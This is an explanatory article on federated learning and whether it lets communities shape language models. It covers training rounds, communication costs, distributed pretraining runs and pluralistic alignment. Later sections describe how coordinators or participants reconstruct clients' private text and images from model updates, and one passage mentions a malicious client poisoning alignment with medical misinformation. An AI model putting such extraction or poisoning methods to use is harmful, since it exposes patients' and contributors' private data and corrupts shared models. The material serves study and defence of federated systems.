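# Federated learning and whether it can reflect local values and contexts

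## What federated learning is and what is claimed for it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, such as phones, hospitals, banks or community organisations, without first gathering the data in one place. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central organisation, which merges them into a single model. Engineers at Google designed the method in 2016 to help protect phone users' privacy. Some researchers now also claim that communities with different languages, practices and norms could use it to shape how a shared model behaves while keeping control of their data.

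A client is any device, organisation or group that holds local data and takes part in training. The coordinator is the organisation that runs the central server, chooses the model and the training objective, and combines what the clients send. A model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. A model update is the change in those numbers that one client computes from its own data. Training happens in rounds. The European Union's *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025) describes a cycle in which the server sends a starting model to the clients, each client trains it on its own data and sends back the new parameters or the change in them, and the server combines these into one model, usually by a weighted average. The server then sends out the combined model and the cycle repeats, for a fixed number of rounds or until the model performs well enough.

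Federated learning differs greatly in practice depending on who the clients are. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms "cross-device" and "cross-silo" for the two common settings. Cross-device learning runs on phones and similar devices. In principle it can involve up to ten billion of them, with perhaps 50 to 5,000 taking part in any one round. The standard example is Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, where phones help train the model that predicts the next word a person will type. The coordinator does not address any phone by name, and a given phone will probably take part in a training task only once. In each round, 5% or more of the phones drop out because a battery runs low or a connection fails.

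Cross-silo learning typically involves 2 to 100 organisations, which the coordinator can identify and which are almost always online. Four American cancer centres run such a system, the Cancer AI Alliance, and are testing it on eight pilot projects. Fred Hutch (2026), one of the four, describes a project led by the mathematical modeller Clemens Grassberger, who wants to predict which patients with cancer in their bones would gain most from early radiation. He chooses a model using Fred Hutch's own records and sends it to the other centres. Each centre trains it behind its own firewall on roughly 70% of its de-identified data and keeps the rest for testing the merged model. According to The ASCO Post's *AI as Collaborator in Cancer Research and in Clinical Care*, the alliance's first dataset covers more than a million patients.

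Neither sort of client is a community, if that means people who share a language, a place, a practice or a set of norms. A phone belongs to one person, who may belong to several communities, and a cancer centre treats patients from many. A client corresponds to a community only when someone has arranged it that way.

### From data that stay put to data under control

The name comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), which describes "a loose federation of participating devices" under a central server. McMahan and colleagues thought the method suited problems where data from real devices train a model better than public substitutes do, where those data are private or large, and where ordinary use of the device supplies the right answers. Typing meets all three conditions. People write to their friends in language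 quite unlike Wikipedia's, what they type includes passwords and private messages, and the next word they enter is the one the model should have predicted. They argued that the method helps privacy by minimising the data shared, since a client sends only what will improve the current model and the server has no reason to keep it afterwards. They added that users would still have to trust the server to some extent.

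For several years, the definition of federated learning specified where the data was kept. Under the version that Avent and colleagues proposed in 2019, each client stores its raw data locally and does not exchange or transfer it. In *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), Daly, Eichner and colleagues at Google redefined the term by what clients control, and no longer specified where the computation happens. They wrote that a complete system lets clients "maintain full control over their data", over the set of workloads (computing jobs) that may use the data, and over how far those jobs anonymise what they release.

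Google has since built a system that fits only the newer wording. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how phones taking part in Gboard training now upload the training data themselves, in encrypted form, to trusted execution environments. These are sections of server hardware that run specified code on data the operator cannot read, and that can prove which code they ran. A public log lists the programs that may decrypt the uploads. The usual one-line description of federated learning, that the data never leave the device, therefore no longer fits its best-known application. Phone owners can opt out, and auditors can inspect which programs may access the data, but this control does not let either group decide what the keyboard model should be good at.

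### The case for distributed alignment

The larger claim concerns a late stage in making large language models, the systems behind chatbots. After a model has learned from an enormous body of text, its developers adjust it towards answers that people prefer, a step known as alignment or post-training. They use preference data, usually collected by showing a person a prompt and two responses and asking which is better. The developers train a reward model on many such pairs to score responses, then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses without changing too much from its starting point. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the pairs. With either method, the result depends on whose judgements are used. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical text on these training methods, lists culture,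 expertise, instructions and fatigue among the things that shift such judgements. Some pairs have no correct answer, because one reader wants detail that another finds long-winded.

In *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026) argue against what they call the "centralization assumption", that a developer must gather, store and process these judgements in one place under its own control. They want distributed training to be the default instead. The term covers both federated learning and a serverless variant in which clients exchange models directly with their neighbours. They give three arguments for this change.

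The first benefit claimed for federated learning is data sovereignty. A clinician's rating of an answer about a diagnosis may carry information about a patient. A lawyer's rating may reveal privileged deliberation, and a citizen's rating of a model's political commentary records that citizen's opinions. European, American, Brazilian and Chinese privacy laws all restrict what a company may do with such data, including whether it may train on data collected for another purpose. If the ratings stay with the people who made them and only protected updates are shared, hospitals and law firms that could never hand over the raw records might still take part. This seems right, but Jiang and colleagues overreach when they call the arrangement "architecturally compliant". They concede a few lines earlier that compliance depends on consent, de-identification and the jurisdiction, and the European Union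 document warns against assuming that updates are anonymous.

The argument from pluralism matters most for local values. Preference datasets over-represent English-speaking, Western and high-income people, and Jiang and colleagues think the cause is structural. A company that collects judgements centrally needs annotators it can recruit, check and pay through one organisation, so recruitment favours a few places and a few kinds of worker. Crowdsourcing platforms add to this bias because they attract people in particular economic circumstances. Even a well-funded multilingual project cannot cover the range of human languages and cultures at the scale that leading models need. Distributed training would change who can contribute. Jiang and colleagues imagine a rural hospital in Kenya, a legal clinic in Bangladesh and a community media organisation in Bolivia each adding its judgements to a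 shared model without handing over its data.

Other work supports this diagnosis. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, cite several studies in which language models lean towards male, White, American, liberal and wealthy perspectives. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls this tendency the "Silicon Valley default". *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) adds that developers often treat annotators as interchangeable, which hides how annotators' lives and working conditions affect their labels on subjects such as harm. In the experiments for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), the outcome of alignment changed with who gave the feedback, and also with technical choices such as the rating scale and the method of combining conflicting ratings.

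Jiang and colleagues' diagnosis is better supported than their remedy. The Kenyan, Bangladeshi and Bolivian clients are hypothetical, and each would need staff to produce the ratings and machines to train on. Current practice also has problems other than pooling. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) showed that certain preferences cannot be learned at all with existing ways of collecting them. The team addressed this centrally, by publishing a better-designed dataset for anyone to use, although Jiang and colleagues blame the problem on centralisation.

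The remaining argument for federated learning is that it scales better and is more robust. Aligning one leading model already takes thousands of contractors, and Jiang and colleagues expect the cost of central annotation to grow faster than the number of languages and uses it has to serve, although they offer no figures. In federated learning, each new client adds both judgements and computing power. An attacker who corrupts a central dataset also corrupts every model trained on it, whereas a malicious client can tamper only with its own contribution, which the coordinator can then try to limit. This argument conflicts with the one from pluralism, because Jiang and colleagues admit that no existing method can tell an attacker's update from that of a community with unusual but sincere views. They give the example of a community that distrusts medical institutions and someone injecting medical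 misinformation.

The case for federated learning depends on its access to data that central training cannot obtain. If the judgements that would correct a model's narrowness belong to people who cannot or will not hand them over, a somewhat worse training method applied to much wider data could still produce the better model. The case does not require federated training to fit a given dataset better. In the paper's small test, with 120 preference pairs and five simulated clients, ordinary pooled training reached a lower error than every distributed method. Jiang and colleagues also accept that plain averaging may produce a model that suits nobody when clients disagree. They reply that central training faces the same disagreements and usually settles them in favour of the majority, so either approach needs some further mechanism to preserve minority preferences.

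### Four questions in the word "local"

Much of the appeal of this case comes from the word "local", which covers several separate matters:

- Where do the data sit?
- Does the model learn local context, meaning the facts, vocabulary and conditions of a particular place or group?
- Do local values, a group's judgements about which answers are better, change what the model does?
- Who controls the model: who sets its objective, approves its release and can withdraw it?

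Suppose the Kenyan hospital joins a federated project and keeps its clinicians' ratings on its own server. Whether the shared model learns which drugs the hospital stocks, or how patients there describe a fever, depends on what the ratings contain and how much of it survives merging with other participants' contributions. The model could learn these facts without learning the clinicians' values. They might consistently prefer answers that bring the family into a conversation about a grave diagnosis, for example, and the model might still not give such answers, even to people at that hospital. Even if the model learned both, taking part in training wouldn't by itself give the hospital a say over the next version. Jiang and colleagues themselves list control of the server, and what recourse a community has if the merged model harms it, as unsolved problems.

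Real systems also show that keeping data local is neither necessary nor sufficient for local influence. The cancer centres keep their own records, and their merged model may well pick up differences between their patients, but it predicts risk. Whether a patient thinks early radiation is worth the burden is a question of values, which the training does not address. A published preference dataset is stored in one place and open to all, yet it can still include the judgements of groups that developers had overlooked. Keeping data local may persuade a community to take part, which is a weaker but more plausible claim.

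### Three meanings of a pluralistic model

Even if many communities influence a model, they may want different things from it. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can be pluralistic, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents the full range of reasonable answers. It is named after the "Overton window", the political science term for the range of opinions the public finds acceptable. If asked about the streets, it would give the cases for expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and leaving access as it is. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless decision produces false balance.

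A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a single perspective that a user or developer specifies. If told to put people with limited mobility first, it would reason from that priority throughout. This comes closest to what a community usually means by a model that reflects its values. However, the model can caricature people when given a broad label such as a nationality, because the label hides the differences among them.

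A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If half of the residents favour broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model's answers should fall in the same proportions. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), meaning that the model's probability of giving answer y to question x should roughly equal the share of people in reference group g who give it. Such a model is useful for simulating a survey but less useful for giving advice, since it will repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it. Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that standard alignment makes models less distributionally pluralistic.

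Federated training affects each of these aims differently. Judgements from more communities could widen the range of answers a model counts as reasonable, or bring the proportions of its answers closer to those of a real population. Steering also requires a way to tell the model whose perspective to take, which a merged model does not gain just because its training data came from many places. Jiang and colleagues do not clearly separate these aims. They describe Overton models as representing the distribution of human values, and they list models that adapt to individual users third. A model that pleases each user may still represent a population's disagreements badly, which is why Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation as a related but separate problem.

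They also insist that anyone who claims pluralism must say which people the claim refers to, and they show why with an example. Two groups of equal size answer a question with two options. In one group 80% choose the first answer and in the other 20% do, so the overall split is even. A model that reverses the groups, predicting 20% for the first and 80% for the second, still gets the overall split right, although it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. A coordinator who checked only the overall figure would find no error.

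## How a round of training works and what it costs to communicate

Federated training also aims to lower the average error across all the clients' examples. The standard method is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in the paper that gave the field its name. Many later methods keep its cycle and change one or two steps.

A model's loss is a number that measures how badly it does on an example. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest, so training repeatedly moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the length of each move.

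### One round, step by step

At the start of round t the coordinator holds a model with parameters w_t. The round then runs as follows.

1. The coordinator picks some of the clients at random. McMahan and colleagues picked a tenth of them in most of their smaller experiments.
2. It sends each chosen client the current parameters, w_t.
3. Each client k divides its n_k examples into small batches. For each batch b it takes one step, w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b), where ℓ is the loss, ∇ℓ its gradient and η the learning rate. It may go through all its data several times.
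4. The client sends back the parameters it ended with, w_k, or the difference between these and w_t.
5. The coordinator averages the results, weighting each client by its share of the examples: w_{t+1} = Σ_k (n_k / n) w_k.

Here n is the total number of examples held by the clients taking part, so the weights add up to one even when some clients are absent. *OpenFedLLM* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a software framework for adapting language models through federated learning, gives the rule in this form.

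Suppose one client holds 900 examples and another holds 100, and the coordinator sends both the value 0.5 for a single parameter. Local training changes it to 1.0 on the larger client and 0.0 on the smaller. The coordinator weights each result by the client's share of the examples, so the new shared value is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.0 = 0.9. The result is the same if the clients send only their changes, +0.5 and −0.5, because the weighted change is +0.4. Both clients start the next round from 0.9, which is further than 0.5 was from the smaller client's locally trained value of 0.0. In a real model, the coordinator does this sum for millions or billions of parameters.

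Averaging parameters doesn't always produce a working model. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images, and averaged their parameters. The average was useless when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. This is why the server begins every round by sending all the clients the same model.

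### The same objective as pooled training

Keeping the data apart does not change the quantity that training is meant to minimise. Write f_i(w) for the loss on example i. A developer who had pooled all n examples would minimise their average loss, F(w) = (1/n) Σ_i f_i(w). Now sort the examples by owner. If client k's examples have an average loss of F_k(w), their losses add up to n_k F_k(w), and the overall average becomes

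F(w) = Σ_k (n_k / n) F_k(w).

This is the objective of federated averaging, and McMahan and colleagues derived it in just this way, by regrouping the pooled sum.

For example, suppose the larger of the two clients above has a loss of (w − 1)² on each example, which is lowest at w = 1, and the smaller has a loss of w² on each example, which is lowest at w = 0. The objective is then 0.9(w − 1)² + 0.1w², which is lowest at w = 0.9. A company that had copied all 1,000 examples onto one server would also get 0.9.

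If each client takes only one gradient step per round, using all its data, federated averaging exactly matches training on the pooled data. The weighted average of the clients' results is w − η Σ_k (n_k / n) ∇F_k(w), the same update the pooled trainer would have made. With many local steps, the two methods give different results. When clients' data differ, their models can move apart and pull the average away from the intended minimum, a problem called client drift. Extra local steps can also improve accuracy slightly. On the digit task, federated averaging reached 99.44%, while the one-step version stopped at 99.22%. McMahan and colleagues guessed that averaging makes a model less likely to memorise its training examples. Neither effect is a way to give a small client more influence over the model.

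A group that supplies a tenth of the examples gets a tenth of the weight, whether those examples sit on its own server or on the developer's, so federating does not by itself make a model more plural. But it can add examples that the developer could not otherwise use. Suppose the smaller client is a hospital that will not hand over its 100 ratings. A developer training centrally has only the other 900 and sets the parameter to 1.0. If the hospital is willing to join a federation, the parameter ends at 0.9.

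This arithmetic illustrates Jiang and colleagues' argument about data that people cannot or will not centralise. It also limits the argument, because the hospital's ratings move the model only in proportion to their number. If the hospital would have sent the ratings to the developer under a contract, federated training adds no pluralism.

### Why clients train for many steps between messages

The one-step version, called FedSGD, closely matches training on pooled data but needs a great many rounds. McMahan and colleagues were designing for phones that upload at 1 megabyte per second or less, join only while charging on free wi-fi, and take part in a few rounds a day. Computing on the phone takes almost no time by comparison, because each phone holds little data and has a fairly fast processor. So they had each phone do far more computation per round, hoping to need fewer rounds.

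For the digit task, they divided the images among 100 clients and counted the rounds needed to reach 99% accuracy. With the images shuffled evenly, FedSGD took 626 rounds. Federated averaging took 20 when each client went through its data five times in batches of ten. They then sorted the images so that most clients held only two of the ten digits. FedSGD took 483 rounds on the sorted images, and federated averaging with the same settings as before took 229. The best of the eight federated averaging settings they tried took 173 rounds, and three of the eight were slower than FedSGD.

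Differences between clients did not always reduce the saving in rounds. In another test, each of the 1,146 speaking roles in Shakespeare's plays was a client, and the model learned to predict the next character in a line. Federated averaging cut the rounds needed from 3,906 to 41, a factor of 95. When the researchers spread the lines evenly across the clients instead, the factor was only 13. They suspected that a few roles with many lines made long local training especially worthwhile. On 10 million social media posts, grouped by more than 500,000 authors, the rounds needed to reach a modest accuracy fell from 820 to 35.

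The paper's headline claim of a 10 to 100 times saving in communication is therefore reasonable for its more natural datasets but too high for the one with the sharpest divisions between clients. More local work also helps only up to a point. On the Shakespeare task, very long local training could make progress stall or reverse.

### What one round costs for a large language model

The largest model in those experiments had about 5 million parameters, while a small modern language model has 7 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the language model takes up 14 gigabytes, so in each round a client must download 14 gigabytes and upload the same amount. Over 100 rounds that is 2.8 terabytes per client. One upload would take about 19 minutes at 100 megabits per second, and nearly four hours at the speed McMahan and colleagues assumed for phones.

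Most federated work on language models avoids this much communication by using adapters, small sets of added parameters that clients train while the rest of the model stays fixed. LoRA, the common kind, represents the change to a large matrix of parameters as the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while two thin matrices of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096 have 131,072 in total, less than 1% as many.

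Suppose the adapter for the whole 7-billion-parameter model has 40 million parameters. Each client then sends 80 megabytes and receives 80 megabytes per round, 175 times less than with the full model, and the upload takes about six seconds at 100 megabits per second. Over 100 rounds, the total is 16 gigabytes. Real adapters vary in size with the width of the strips and the number of grids that have them. Jiang and colleagues put the figure at hundreds of megabytes per round for models of this size. *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that adapters cut communication by 98.5% for models of 8 billion parameters, which would leave about 240 megabytes each way at 16 bits.

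Computing is also affordable at this scale. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, 100 rounds took each client one or two hours on a single graphics processor. That makes the technical side of joining fairly realistic for a clinic or community organisation with a modest budget.

Adapters suit fine-tuning, the stage at which developers adjust a finished model. Ye and colleagues consider them unsuitable for pretraining, the long first stage of learning from general text. A group that joins through an adapter therefore starts with whatever the model learned, or failed to learn, during pretraining.

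### Pretraining over slow links

In ordinary pretraining, thousands of processors in one data centre each compute a gradient on their share of the data and combine the results at every step, which requires very fast connections. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), a method from Google DeepMind, relaxes this requirement in the same way as federated averaging. Several groups of processors each train a full copy of the model for H steps, often 30 or 100, before combining their results.

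DiLoCo treats the average change across the M copies as a gradient, Δ = (1/M) Σ_m (θ − θ_m), where θ is the last shared model and θ_m is copy m after its local steps. It then updates θ using Δ and momentum, which carries over part of the updates from earlier rounds. Subtracting Δ alone from θ would give the plain average of the copies.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared this with ordinary training at nine model sizes, using the same amount of text for both methods at each size. Some of the final losses on unseen text are below, and lower is better.

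| Parameters | Ordinary training | DiLoCo, 2 copies | DiLoCo, 4 copies | DiLoCo, 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not reported |

Splitting training across more copies of a model increases the loss, but the penalty shrinks as models grow. At 10 billion parameters, the penalty is 0.3% with four copies, and two copies do slightly better than standard training, even though DiLoCo cut total communication more than a hundredfold. The improvement probably comes from DiLoCo's momentum step rather than from distribution, since DiLoCo with a single copy also reached a loss of 2.086.

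In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) reduced communication demands further by sending the model in pieces, continuing to train while each piece was in transit, and rounding each number to four bits. They trained a model of 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Its loss was 2.45, the same as with ordinary training, and the machines exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. They estimate that the run would take under nine hours instead of 1,097 on a link of 1 gigabit per second.

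Every copy still had to wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, lets the central server combine whichever copies are ready. In a test with eight copies of a 5-billion-parameter model and a trillion tokens, the method averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training. In a simulation of the frequent breakdowns expected among 1.2 million chips, the decoupled system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for the ordinary one. Skipping a slow copy does little harm when all the copies draw on the same data, but in a federation of communities it could leave out the only copy trained on a particular community's data.

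Unreliable connections are harder to handle, because a failed exchange leaves the copies of the model different from one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the full synchronisation with partial exchanges that keep these differences small. Its results are comparable to DiLoCo's or closely match them.

### Photon and Covenant-72B

Two projects outside Google have trained whole models across distant sites. Sani, Iacob and colleagues (2024), in *Photon*, used machines in England, Utah, Texas, Quebec and Maharashtra and described the work as federated learning from the start. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is in effect choosing among, so lower is better. Their federated models had lower perplexity than ordinary ones at every size they report: 20.1 against 23.2 at 1.3 billion parameters, 15.7 against 18.2 at 3 billion, and 13.8 against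 16.6 at 7 billion.

These gaps are suspiciously large. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the difference at 7 billion parameters is about 0.18 in loss. Charles and colleagues found loss differences of only a few thousandths with two copies. They used the same public collection of web text and tuned both methods over wide ranges at most sizes. Sani and colleagues attribute much of their gain to combining small batches with very high learning rates, which made their central runs break down. Averaging may well make that combination possible. But the federated and central runs also differed in their training settings, so the comparison shouldn't be taken as evidence that federation itself lowers perplexity by a sixth.

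Over a 10-gigabit link, Photon took 95.6 hours to train the 7-billion-parameter model to the same perplexity that central training reached in 147.9 hours. Photon cut communication time from 97 hours to about six minutes but nearly doubled computing time, from 51 hours to 95.5, so central training would have finished first in a data centre with much faster connections.

In the largest run, described in *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet links. Participants could join and leave without anyone's approval. Up to 20 contributed to each round, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run. Each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, so participation was limited to those with a small data centre's worth of hardware.

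Heavy compression made the run possible. Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers in its update, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position. This took 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed at full 32-bit precision, a 146-fold reduction. Douillard and colleagues had found that simply dropping numbers damages training. Lidin and colleagues avoided this by having each participant keep what it had not sent and add it, slightly reduced, to the next round's update, so that small but persistent changes would eventually be sent. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication.

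The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained centrally on almost twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, it scored lower, at 80.6% against 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the two models differ in data and training recipe as well as in where they were trained. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023. Still, the result is strong evidence that joint pretraining at this size is possible over slow links.

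### Separate machines or separate data owners

Almost none of this pretraining used data from separate owners. In the three Google studies, one company ran all the machines and divided up the text itself. Sani and colleagues split a public dataset randomly into 64 equal shards, so their clients in Quebec and Maharashtra held similar samples of the same collection of web pages. In a smaller test, also with public text, clients held different kinds of writing, such as academic papers, Wikipedia articles and books. Training went about as well as with evenly mixed data when every client took part in every round, but it was more erratic when only some did.

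The participants in Covenant-72B owned their machines, but the organisers assigned each of them portions of a public web collection to train on. An automatic validator checked whether each participant's update improved the model more on the assigned text than on other text, and gave a negative score if it did not. This check is meant to catch people who copy others' work, but it would probably also penalise a participant who trained on her own community's writing instead of the assigned text. Open participation of this kind increases the supply of computing power, but the organisers still choose the data.

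*Simple Yet Effective* (2025), a paper on extracting private data from federated models, argues that federated pretraining is rarely necessary because pretraining text is mostly public, and infeasible because the messages are too large. The newer results have made the objection about size largely outdated. The first objection holds for text that is already on the web, but not for text that its owners keep off it. *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated* (2024), an earlier paper on Photon, proposes that organisations with moderate amounts of private text could pretrain a model together without disclosing the text to one another. Photon's published experiments do not test that proposal.

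*A Step Toward Federated Pretraining of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is further from federated pretraining than its title suggests. The researchers keep both an image model and a language model fixed and train only the small component that connects them, again on public datasets.

Evidence about data from separate sources comes mainly from fine-tuning. Li and colleagues trained language models to identify drugs, tests and medical problems in clinical notes from different institutions, using adapters and a modified averaging rule. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines missed items and false alarms into a score between 0 and 1. With two sites, the federated model scored 0.850 on one site's notes, and a model trained on the pooled notes scored 0.856. With three sites, the widest gap was between 0.803 for the federated model and 0.840 for the pooled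 one. The researchers held all the notes themselves, which let them train the pooled model for comparison, but the institutions weren't collaborating.

Pooling the data sometimes has a clearer advantage, even when federated training has the same objective. *Med-MMFL* (2026), a benchmark of federated methods on several types of medical data, found differences of less than 1 to 1.5% between pooled and federated models on most datasets, but on one collection of chest X-rays the pooled model was nearly 7% more accurate than the best federated one.

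For an institution that will not pool its data, the alternative to federated training is training alone. On the harder task of linking related items, such as a drug and its dose, Li and colleagues report that the federated model scored 0.860 on one site's notes, compared with 0.648 for single-site training. However, 0.648 is an average over models trained at each site, including one trained without any notes from the test hospital. A hospital that trained on its own notes might have done considerably better and gained less by joining. Ye and colleagues found that federated models beat individually trained ones across their tests. On one financial benchmark, their federated 7-billion-parameter model outscored GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, while a model trained by one client alone did not.

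## What leaves the client and how it is protected

A hospital that joins a federation keeps its records, but in every round it sends out a model update computed from them. Someone who sees the update can sometimes reconstruct the records from it. Whether this succeeds depends on the model, how much data went into the update and who sees it. Engineers use secure aggregation to hide individual updates from the coordinator, differential privacy to limit what anyone can learn from the combined result, and trusted hardware to train on data that the coordinator cannot read.

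### Why an update can reveal the data behind it

Neural networks consist largely of linear layers, which multiply a list of inputs x by weights W and add a bias b to give the output y = Wx + b. For one output and one training example, let δ be the rate at which the loss rises as that output rises. The gradient for that output's weights is δx, and the gradient for its bias is δ. Anyone who sees both gradients can divide the first by the second and get x exactly, as long as δ is not zero.

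Suppose a clinic trains on one patient's record, the numbers 2, 5 and 1, and δ is 0.4. The weight gradients are 0.8, 2.0 and 0.4, and the bias gradient is 0.4. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives back 2, 5 and 1. Sending the change in the parameters after one training step would be no safer, because the learning rate scales all four gradients equally and cancels in the division.

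When the gradients come from more than one record, dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives a blend of the records. If a second patient has the record 4, 1 and 3 and a δ of 0.1, the summed weight gradients are 1.2, 2.1 and 0.7, the summed bias gradient is 0.5, and the division gives 2.4, 4.2 and 1.4. This blend is four parts the first record to one part the second, and it matches neither patient. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) describes attacks that start from this property of linear layers. A layer with hundreds of outputs gives hundreds of blends in different proportions, and an attacker can sometimes use them to separate the records.

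*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) gives the weight gradient for a whole batch as ∇_W ℓ = Xᵀ∇_Y ℓ, where the rows of X are the inputs and Y holds the outputs. In a language model, the inputs to the early layers stand for words from a known vocabulary, so the attacker has a finite list of possibilities. Large batches and many local training steps make it harder to separate the inputs.

### What researchers have recovered

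Recent studies conflict on whether an attacker can reconstruct images from the updates that clients send. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, studied an "honest-but-curious" coordinator, which follows the rules but examines whatever it receives. In the attacks they tested, the coordinator guesses an image and keeps adjusting it until it would produce the client's update. They conclude that reconstructing images this way "appears improbable" for modern image classifiers and object detectors, even when the update comes from a single image. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, report that an equally passive attacker recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128.

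The two teams tested different attacks. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi calculate the inputs directly, much as in the clinic example. Valadi and colleagues had excluded such attacks because they typically require a coordinator that alters the model, but that reason no longer holds in general. However, the newer result covers only one-step training, in which each client sends a pure gradient, so it is weaker evidence about federated averaging with many local steps.

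Text is harder to recover than images because a word, unlike a pixel, can be useless when it is only nearly correct. Li and Li tested how much text a curious coordinator could recover from one client's update, scoring its overlap with the original on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. With GPT-J-6B, a language model of 6 billion parameters, and long film reviews, their method scored 89.3 for batches of four and 76.4 for batches of 16, compared with 58.4 and 31.6 for the best earlier method. On short sentences from reviews, it scored 92.6 for batches of 16. It also worked in five languages without adjustment, although French and Italian scores fell faster as batches grew. Text still leaked when the client ran several training steps before sending its update.

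Many federated projects send only adapters, but these can still expose training data even though few parameters leave the client. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) perfectly recovered batches of 128 texts from a 7-billion-parameter model. With the smaller GPT2-Large, their attack failed completely on two of three datasets once batches reached 64 texts. The attack depends on adapters that squeeze the model's internal signals through a narrow layer, and they note that it would not directly apply to other kinds. The study therefore doesn't settle how much risk there is with LoRA, the most common choice.

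Compressing updates does not reliably protect the client's text either. Chen and colleagues discarded the smallest 99% of the numbers in each update and still recovered roughly a quarter of the text. Lidin and colleagues dropped about the same share to save bandwidth.

In all these attacks, the coordinator is the attacker. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary participant can also recover other clients' data. Every client receives each new shared model, so it can compare successive versions and subtract its own contribution. In one test, four other clients each trained on 32 short sentences from film reviews, and the attacker recovered 100 of the 128 sentences word for word, with no false ones. The best result on the larger mixtures, where earlier methods recovered no exact sentences,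 was 80.2%.

The attack works under fairly narrow conditions. The clients trained all the model's parameters, not an adapter, and the full attack works only on models with a particular internal layout. Recovery fell to about 40% when the sum covered 512 sentences, dropped sharply for texts of 96 tokens, and approached zero for very large sums. A federation of a few organisations that fine-tune such a model on short texts should take the risk seriously, but a keyboard model that averages updates from thousands of phones per round is a much harder target.

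The finished model can also leak information about its training data, even if nobody sees the updates. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tested whether an attacker could tell which texts a developer had used to fine-tune a language model with LoRA. The attack reached an AUC of 0.775, which means that, given one text from the fine-tuning data and one from elsewhere, it would rate the fine-tuning text as more likely to have been used 77.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. If the data came from a support group or a clinic, the fact that it included someone's text may itself be sensitive.

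### Secure aggregation

The coordinator needs only the sum of the clients' updates. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the coordinator this sum while hiding the individual updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the coordinator adds up the masked updates.

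Suppose clients A, B and C have values of 5, 3 and −2 to contribute for one parameter. A and B share the mask 40, A and C share 17, and B and C share 88.

| Client | True update | Masks | What the coordinator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +40 +17 | 62 |
| B | 3 | −40 +88 | 51 |
| C | −2 | −17 −88 | −107 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The coordinator learns only that the three updates total 6. Real protocols do the arithmetic on a scale that wraps round like a clock face, so that a masked number looks random. To get a weighted average, each client multiplies its update by its number of examples before adding the masks. If C's connection fails after A and B have sent their numbers, the masks 17 and 88 stay in the total. To prepare for this, clients share encrypted pieces of their secrets in advance. If enough clients remain, they can then help the coordinator remove the leftover masks.

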